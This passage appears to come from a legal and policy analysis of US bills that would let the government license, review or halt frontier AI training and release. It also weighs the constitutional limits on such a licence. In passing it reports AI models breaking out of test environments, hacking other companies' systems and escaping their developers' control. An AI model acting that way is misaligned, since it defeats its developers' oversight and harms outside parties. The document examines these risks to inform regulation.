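Officials could still use the same pressure to influence training. The company in the example will need the government's goodwill in June 2027, when its model is ready for release. If an official asked it in February to postpone the run, no law would require it to agree, but it would have to weigh the cost of a delay against the risk that the official's colleagues would later restrict the finished model.

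## Bills in Congress that would require approval or let the government stop a model

Officials have little power over training today, and giving them more would take a new statute. Members of Congress have proposed several since 2024, most of which deal with finished models. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also let the Commerce Secretary halt a training run already under way. But none of the six main proposals would make the company in the example ask permission before starting on 1 March. A separate bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), comes closer to a training licence. According to Wilkins's report, it would require AI labs to have federal permits to work on advanced AI.

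### A veto over release

In December 2024, Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry and cyber operations. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test of how much a model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The developer would have run the test and sent the office the results, along with notice that it wanted to release the model. The under secretary in charge could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough.

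The bill gave the under secretary a veto but did not require developers to get a licence. The under secretary could review a model but did not have to, and if the office did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The bill did not require developers to wait during the 90 days. It banned only the release of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, and left timelines to later regulations. Without such regulations, a developer could have sent its notice and released the model on the same day.

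Suppose the bill had become law, the regulations required developers to wait, and the office accepted the example company's notice on 1 July 2027. The review could last until 29 September, and the company might hear the result five days later. If the office said no, the company could appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have another 90 days to decide, until early January 2028. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

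The bill defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without any review. The bill would also have required developers to follow government standards for cybersecurity and for adversarial testing during training. But it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A model still in training is arguably not accessible to any users, so a developer could have claimed that the standards did not apply until release, too late to prevent theft during training. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

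### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, the bill would apply above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the department could change only by a rule that Congress approved.

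Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting both duties. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, and the U.S. Senate text sets no upper limit. The duties would also cover a developer that has only taken steps to start a training run, so the department could ask the example company about its plans in February.

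The department could not refuse permission for the training run or the release, though. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A company that cooperated could release a model even if it did very badly in the tests. The bill also gives the department no deadline for finishing a test. If testing took a year, the company and the department would probably disagree about whether "participating" meant waiting for the result.

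The bill might lead to a stricter system. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and on monitoring the use of AI hardware. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. But the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress would have to pass another law to create licences. Active regulation is therefore not certain to follow, although Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post about the bill, says it is and calls the information duties and fines a de facto regulatory scheme. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

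### Licences for auditors

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would license the auditors of AI developers, but developers would not need an auditor's permission to build a model. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them.

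The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. FedScoop noted that the sponsors never said when they would introduce it. In July they put its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

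### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the 10^26 trigger and sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

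Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a training licence, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement. The statement only has to give the company's names, offices, main owners and contact details, and does not have to mention the planned run. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, about 0.2% of what the example company pays each day to rent its chips. That company might not have to file at all, because its $432 million run would not make it a large developer unless it spent at least another $568 million on AI over three years.

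The licensed auditors also have limited power. Each very large developer must hire an auditor to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill lists fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as denying the auditor access, but not for having safeguards that the auditor considers inadequate. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

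The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the bill were already law, an order against the example company might work like this:

1. On 1 April 2027, two days after the run passes 10^26 operations, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
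2. The company has until 11 April to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, must decide within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The company loses on 11 May, and the Secretary issues a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, until 9 August, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

The company would be idle for 130 days and, if it kept its data centre, would pay $624 million in chip rental. Ignoring the order would cost up to $10 million a day, about twice the rent. A person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind the data centre's owner if the owner knew about it and helped the company carry on.

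Before a final order, a company could bring only constitutional claims in court. Afterward, it could ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The company would still have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department's letter took effect with no hearing and no expiry date. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

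How often a Secretary could use the power depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away, so a Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a biological weapon meets the test today. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but if it did not, the emergency power would be close to a standing veto over the largest models.

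The power is also narrow because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models derived from one that an order names. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that leaves out most of the Claude models the company released in 2026. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the department could adjust it to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill also directs officials to take into account better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

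Like the June draft, the bill has no clause covering planned runs, so the company could also contest any order the Secretary served before the run passed 10^26 operations at the end of March.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was pressing for a September markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Containment rules would apply while a developer is still testing a model, but they too would not require permission to train one.

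### Proposals without a bill text

Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. According to a September Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them.

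The three senators running the talks were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Who runs the tests matters because if companies do, officials can block a model only on evidence its developer produced, as in Romney's bill. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts.

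In November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in the House. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text keeps that phrase, the test will be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition, but the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the wording. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of frontier bills describes a further power, not mentioned in the announcement, that would let the government's testing office limit the inputs to frontier development. If the final text includes that power, the office could cap the size of a training run without licensing it.

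| Proposal | Trigger | What the government could stop | Who decides, and how fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | More than 10^26 operations | Release | Under secretary at Commerce, within 90 days | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | More than 10^26 operations | Release by a developer that does not cooperate | Energy Department; no deadline for tests | In committee |
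| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 operations; audits above $500 million in revenue | Its licences apply to auditors | Commerce's testing office certifies auditors | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations | Training, release or internal use, in an emergency | Commerce Secretary; orders last 45 days, then 90 | Introduced in July |
| Senate leaders' draft | Most advanced capabilities | Release | Under negotiation in September | No published text |
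| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outline |

### What the new Congress changes

Every bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won the November midterm elections and will then take control of Congress. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Democrats helped write all six proposals, so the change of chairs probably won't end the effort, and it may help the versions that give the government more power.

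President Trump could still veto any bill. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of imposing any strict requirements on companies. The administration has put much more pressure on developers since then, but asking for voluntary commitments leaves it freer than a statute with deadlines and hearings would. A licensing law before 2029 therefore seems unlikely without a serious accident or a change of mind in the White House.

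The example company can be fairly confident that no new law will require it to get approval by 1 March. An emergency power is a slightly greater concern because the FRONTIER Act gives developers a year before they must register but sets no such delay for emergency orders. The Secretary could issue one as soon as a similar bill became law.

### The case for approval

Most supporters of government approval for powerful models want it required before the models are used. Their best argument for not waiting until public release is that a model can do damage before then. Rep. Sara Jacobs points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A veto over release would not have prevented those incidents, because the developers were still testing the models.

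In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders, joined by Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and others. The groups want models examined before "internal" as well as external deployment, and they want the government to set binding safety standards. They also complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If they are right, officials cannot count on hearing about a problem in time to issue an emergency order.

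The usual reply is that this justifies controls on internal use, which begins once there is a model to test, but not a licence for the training run. That reply holds when a company finishes training a model before deciding whether to use it, but it is less convincing when training and use overlap. They overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model may write and run software for weeks before the developer considers it finished.

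The risk of theft is a better reason to check a developer's security before a training run. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep using them whatever the government later orders, so the security has to be good enough before there is anything worth stealing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies to review safeguards, including protection against theft, while models are being built. It compares the examiners to the Pentagon staff who work in defence contractors' factories.

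An opponent of licensing can accept all of this and still ask why the company should need permission. Congress could set a security standard, send inspectors and punish companies that fell short. Requiring permission would add protection only if a company would otherwise start a run with poor security and the inspectors would not notice in time. An agency with too few staff might well miss the problem, but it would also be slow to issue licences or would issue them without looking closely.

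A licensing law would also move the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Rep. Celeste Maloy appeals to this idea when she argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary must justify stopping a model, although the developer knows far more about it. Compulsory reports and audits would narrow this gap in knowledge, but in a close case the side with the burden of proof will often lose. Anyone who thinks one mistake could kill thousands of people therefore has a good reason to put the burden on the developer.

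### The case against approval

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval. Ripon Advance quotes Obernolte as wanting regulation that keeps pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". If Congress moved Romney's 90-day review from release to training, the example company would wait as long for approval as the run itself would take. Leaving the chips idle for that time would cost another $432 million. Supporters of approval can reply that applying early would avoid most of that cost, but the company would have to describe the run accurately three months ahead. Developers often change their plans in that time, and each important change might need a new approval.

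A second worry is that licensing would protect the companies it was meant to control. Romney's bill included a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", and Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that Congress should not regulate all developers the same way. A high threshold removes most of this worry, because a start-up that cannot afford about $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations would not need a licence. The threshold does not help a company like the one in the example, which can pay for one large run but competes with developers that have spent more than $10 billion. Those developers can employ permanent licensing staff, and officials will probably learn what a normal application looks like by reading theirs. The FRONTIER Act can put lighter duties on the smaller company, whereas a licence is either granted or refused.

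The objection that tests are weak is strongest against approval before training, and people who want strict rules concede much of it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says that there is no common way to tell when a model becomes dangerous, and that regulators can't set requirements without one. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models for most of a year before recommending any standards. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two auditors could easily disagree about that even if they could test the model. An official deciding whether to allow a training run would have to decide before there was a model to test.

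Supporters reply that tests will improve only if developers have to submit to them, and the November framework would give agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels with matching safeguards. That is a good argument for compulsory testing, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do about a model that hasn't been trained. Before the run, the official can examine the company's security, its plans for containing the model and the test results of its previous model. A licence based only on those things would avoid most of this objection, but it would be much narrower than a general power to decide which models are safe to build.

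Opponents also fear that American companies would have to wait for approval while foreign ones would not. The sponsors of Romney's bill shared the concern, and wrote that American developers should "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". DeepSeek's R1 came close to American models that were only months old, so a three-month wait before every large run could use up much of the lead. The best reply is that a foreign laboratory can erase any head start by stealing a finished model, which also saves it the whole cost of training. If approval made American companies much harder to rob, it could preserve more of their lead than the wait would lose. But a security standard with inspections might protect the weights just as well without making companies wait.

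## Constitutional limits on a training licence

Suppose that in January 2027 Congress passes a law forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence from the Commerce Department. A law that explicit would answer the major questions objection, which concerns agencies relying on vague laws. The company planning the March run would then have to argue that the Constitution does not let Congress require the licence.

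No court is known to have decided a case about a rule triggered by training compute. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that contained the first such rule, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have created another. Predictions about how courts would treat a training licence therefore rest on cases about wheat, film censorship, encryption software and social media.

### The commerce power

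Congress must base each law on a power listed in the Constitution, which gives it no general power to keep the public safe. The natural basis for a training licence is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Under settled law, Congress can regulate economic activity inside a single state if such activity, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce. The March run easily qualifies because the company rents chips that have crossed borders and plans to sell the model nationwide.

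The government's hardest case would be a developer that does no business, such as a wealthy foundation that owns its chips, trains a model above the threshold in its own building in Nevada, and never sells or shares it. Its lawyers would cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having guns near schools because possessing a gun there is not an economic activity. They would argue that private research isn't one either.

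To defend a training licence, the government would cite *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) and *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown more wheat than his federal quota allowed and said the extra was for his own farm. Raich and another California patient used home-grown cannabis as medicine. The Court upheld federal control in both cases, reasoning that home production of something with a national market can undermine the regulation of that market. Model weights fit this reasoning well because their holder could quickly sell them or lose them to theft.

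Congress could strengthen its position by requiring a licence only for runs on chips that have crossed a state or national border. The justices in *Lopez* faulted the gun law partly for having no such limit. Few large clusters would be exempt, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The Court has also said that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, but that would not help a foundation that had chosen to train a model, and the foundation would probably lose a challenge to the licence.

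### Is training a model speech?

The free-speech argument against a licence has four premises:

1. Programmers express ideas in the code that trains a model.
2. Developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose what a model learns from and how it should answer.
3. The finished weights, or the answers they produce, are speech.
4. A government that restricts a necessary step towards speech restricts speech.

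The premise that the First Amendment protects code comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to explain ideas. They rejected the licensing rules because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to get a prompt decision from a court.

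*Bernstein* is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) wrongly says that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could hear it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

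Both men in the encryption cases wanted to publish code, which a training licence requirement would still allow. A researcher could post a complete training program online and would need permission only to run it on, say, 100,000 chips for a month. The cases therefore give weak support to a right to train. They would matter much more if officials tried to restrict papers about training methods.

The premise about editorial judgement has better recent support. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that compiling and curating other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do it. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that developers do much the same when they select training data. He says a model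 trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to a model's alignment objectives and guardrails.

This argument is persuasive against a law that tells developers what their models should say. A licence triggered by a training run of 10^26 operations would let the company train on Fox News, MSNBC or both, so it would restrict editorial judgement only indirectly. The Court also sent the *Moody* cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI tool.

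Scholars disagree most sharply about the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, points out that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the marks etched on a CD either, and almost all electronic speech needs decoding. But a CD player reproduces a musician's recording, whereas a model can produce text that nobody has composed.

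Salib and his co-authors consider that decisive for a model's answers too. Developers build models to be able to say almost anything, including opinions that neither the developer nor the user holds. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison add in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that text with no intention behind it is not speech, so users have no free-speech right to receive it. Barthold argues instead that readers have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source. The Supreme Court protected readers in 1965, when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

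Barthold's argument seems the better one for a finished chatbot, because a law against answers critical of the president would harm readers whether or not the chatbot had intentions. The courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it is, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Even if a model's answers are speech, a company challenging a training licence has to show that restricting training restricts that speech. Its best precedent is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth a year, so in 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, targeted a few large papers.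 A compute threshold also restricts an input and exempts all but the largest users.

The government would prefer to compare the licence to a building permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks, the Court said that building permits rarely work as censorship, even though a newspaper needs one for a new printing plant. A training licence is more suspect because it applies only to AI developers. But models do many things besides producing text for people to read, such as designing proteins and breaking into computers. Salib, in a separate law review article, compares AI to loudspeakers and other tools for speech, which get some protection but less than speech itself. A court would probably take a similar position.

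### Is a count of operations content-neutral?

The government's burden in defending a restriction on speech depends on the type of restriction. A content-based rule treats speech differently because of its subject or message, while a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on concert volume, applies regardless of the message. The tests in this table are settled law, but the last column contains predictions.

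| How a court might classify the licence | Test | What the government must show | Who would probably win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic regulation | Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The government |
| Content-neutral burden on speech or on expressive conduct | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim, and a burden not substantially greater than the aim requires | The government, if the licensing criteria are narrow |
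| Content-based restriction | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule | The company, unless the danger is specific and well documented |
| Ban on publishing particular information | The test for prior restraints on publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | The company, in almost every case |

A threshold of 10^26 operations is content-neutral on its face because the count does not depend on the content of the training data. The closest precedent is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned a permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people. The applicants wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana. The Court unanimously upheld the requirement, even though it made speech subject to a licence above a numerical threshold. However, Chicago was managing its own parks, whereas a training licence would apply to a company using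 a private data centre.

Paradis thinks that a law targeting the size of a language model should face strict scrutiny, just as a law on the resolution of images would. That does not follow, even if models are speech. The First Amendment fully protects political signs and music, yet courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on the size of signs or the volume of music.

A licensing law needs grounds for approving or refusing a training run as well as a trigger for review. If officials may consider only the company's protection against theft and its plans for containing the model, their decision does not depend on what the model will say. If they may refuse because the model could explain how to make a pathogen, the law starts to look content-based, since written instructions are usually speech. Mark and Scher expect an approval system to contain both kinds of rules.

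A court could still uphold a content-based criterion. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. It applied a demanding test but did not require proof that the advice would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher think a court could reason similarly about models that help people make biological weapons, but would be more sceptical if the concern were a loss of human control over AI.

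Congress could also endanger the law's neutrality by how it justified the threshold. If it found that large models spread dangerous ideas, rather than that they can break into computer networks, the company would quote the finding in court as evidence that the law targets what models say and not what they do. If Congress copied the lower threshold for biological models from President Biden's order, the threshold itself would depend on the subject of the training data. Paradis might not object to that, because he assumes that models of scientific subjects get only the protection that scientific data gets.

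If the licence is content-neutral, precedent favours the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law, deferring to Congress's judgement about the risk to users' data. Lower courts have also upheld rules about what software does. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that the seller of a currency-trading program register with the government. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), Judge Pillard rejected a challenge to the federal ban on circumventing copyright protection, including the claim that it was a prior restraint.

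The government would still have to justify requiring permission. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics because Massachusetts had not shown that it had seriously tried less restrictive measures. The company would argue that a security standard with inspections could protect the weights without a licence, and that compute is a poor guide to danger. The argument about inspections is stronger, because intermediate scrutiny tolerates an imprecise threshold and this one leaves developers free to train any number of smaller models.

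### Permission in advance

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially hostile to it. Someone who needs permission to speak may give up or wait months, even though no judge has found the speech unlawful.

The cinema owner in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law allowed long delays before a judge reviewed a refusal. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly.

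If *Freedman* applied to training, an agency could not block a training run by leaving the application in a queue. Once the deadline passed, say after 30 days, the Commerce Department would have to grant the licence or defend its refusal before a judge.

*Freedman* probably does not apply in full to a content-neutral licence, but Mark and Scher go too far in concluding that such a licence needs no procedural safeguards. In *Thomas*, the Court excused Chicago from suing each time it refused a permit, but still required standards clear enough for officials to follow and courts to enforce. Chicago's officials could refuse only on listed grounds and normally had to decide within 14 days. By contrast, Rozenshtein called the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic "standardless". If a court treated training as expressive, a licence that gave officials as much discretion as that letter did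 would probably fail.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) shows how far a court might go to keep dangerous information secret. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

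In *The Progressive*, which supporters of a licence might cite to show that the First Amendment yields to catastrophic risk, the judge had the article in front of him, along with sworn statements from officials and scientists about what it revealed. A plan to perform 3 × 10^26 operations contains no such evidence. A court would probably not treat training as the equivalent of publishing an article. If it did, the government could almost never produce enough evidence before a run, and the licence would fail.

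A valid licensing law would not protect a refusal based on a company's opinions. In late August 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic summary judgment on a First Amendment claim in its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) blames officials for making flimsy allegations of a security threat and attacking the company on social media. An official who refused a training licence after similar posts would have trouble persuading a judge that the reason was the company's weak protection against theft.

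### The lawsuits so far

The AI company xAI has brought several of the cases most likely to produce rulings on these questions. In April 2026 it challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit but added a separate equal protection argument. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), so that suit is unlikely to produce a ruling on whether models are speech.

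xAI is also fighting a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, excerpts, says that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech but not a likelihood. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

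In the California case, xAI objects to being compelled to disclose information, so a win for the company would not show that training is speech. It would still matter to Congress, because Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that reporting duties can violate the First Amendment too. Requiring a detailed public report instead of a licence would avoid the prior restraint problem but might create a compelled speech problem. Confidential reports to an agency are probably safer.

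In another case, a Minnesota judge refused to suspend a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether models are speech.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The suit does not challenge a compute rule, but if a judge seriously considered ordering a freeze, the companies could argue that the order would be a prior restraint. Some opponents of AI controls would welcome a court test of that argument. *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball asking which facts would best show that creating frontier AI is "a form of protected expression".

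### Fair notice, fair procedure and compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. A law must therefore make clear what it requires, especially if people can go to prison for breaking it. If a statute set a threshold of 10^26 operations but did not say whether computing used to generate synthetic data counts, a developer and a prosecutor could disagree about whether a run exceeded it.

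Congress could prevent that by writing the rules for counting compute into the statute, punishing only knowing violations, and letting developers ask for a binding answer before they start training. Courts do not demand perfect clarity from business regulations. The judge in the California case thought the training-data law was probably clear enough.

Due process also requires a fair procedure, but only for someone with a legal interest to protect. A company that already holds a licence has a strong claim to notice and a hearing before the government cancels it. A first-time applicant has such a claim only if the statute entitles qualified applicants to a licence. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the Commerce Department had to approve every company that met a published security standard, a refused company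 could demand reasons and a chance to answer them. If the department could instead approve runs it considered in the public interest, the company would have a weaker claim to a hearing but more reason to complain about the absence of standards.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in a 1985 case about building on wetlands that a permit requirement alone is not a taking. In 2002 it held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A company refused a licence would not suffer a total loss, because it could still use its chips for runs below the threshold or to serve existing models, or rent the chips out. Its claim would be stronger if Congress applied the law to runs already under way and officials stopped one after two months, but it would probably still lose.

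Trade secrets are a greater risk for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a pesticide maker's data after promising to keep it confidential. Licence applications would contain valuable model designs and security plans, so Congress would have to decide before anyone applied what officials may share and with whom. The usual remedy for violating the takings clause is payment, so even a successful claim would probably leave the licence requirement in force.

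### Who may move the threshold

Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly, Congress would probably want the Commerce Department to adjust it. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate decisions if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935. It upheld another broad delegation 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

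Congress can let an agency choose the number that triggers a legal duty. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law letting the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug, and so make selling it a crime, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Congress could similarly direct the Commerce Department to set the compute threshold at the lowest level likely to produce models that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. An instruction merely to license "advanced" AI would be easier to attack, though the Court's past rulings suggest it might survive if the rest of the statute explained its purpose.

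The First Amendment may limit the Secretary's power to change the threshold more tightly than the rule on delegation does. Suppose a company that has criticised the administration announces a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, and a week later the Secretary lowers the threshold to 8 × 10^25. Under *Lakewood*, a court can strike down a licensing law closely connected to expression because it gives officials the opportunity to punish critics in this way, without proof that any official has done so. Congress could reduce the risk by setting upper and lower limits for the threshold, requiring published evidence for any change and exempting runs that developers had already started.

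## How a statutory bar on pre-approval below a threshold would work

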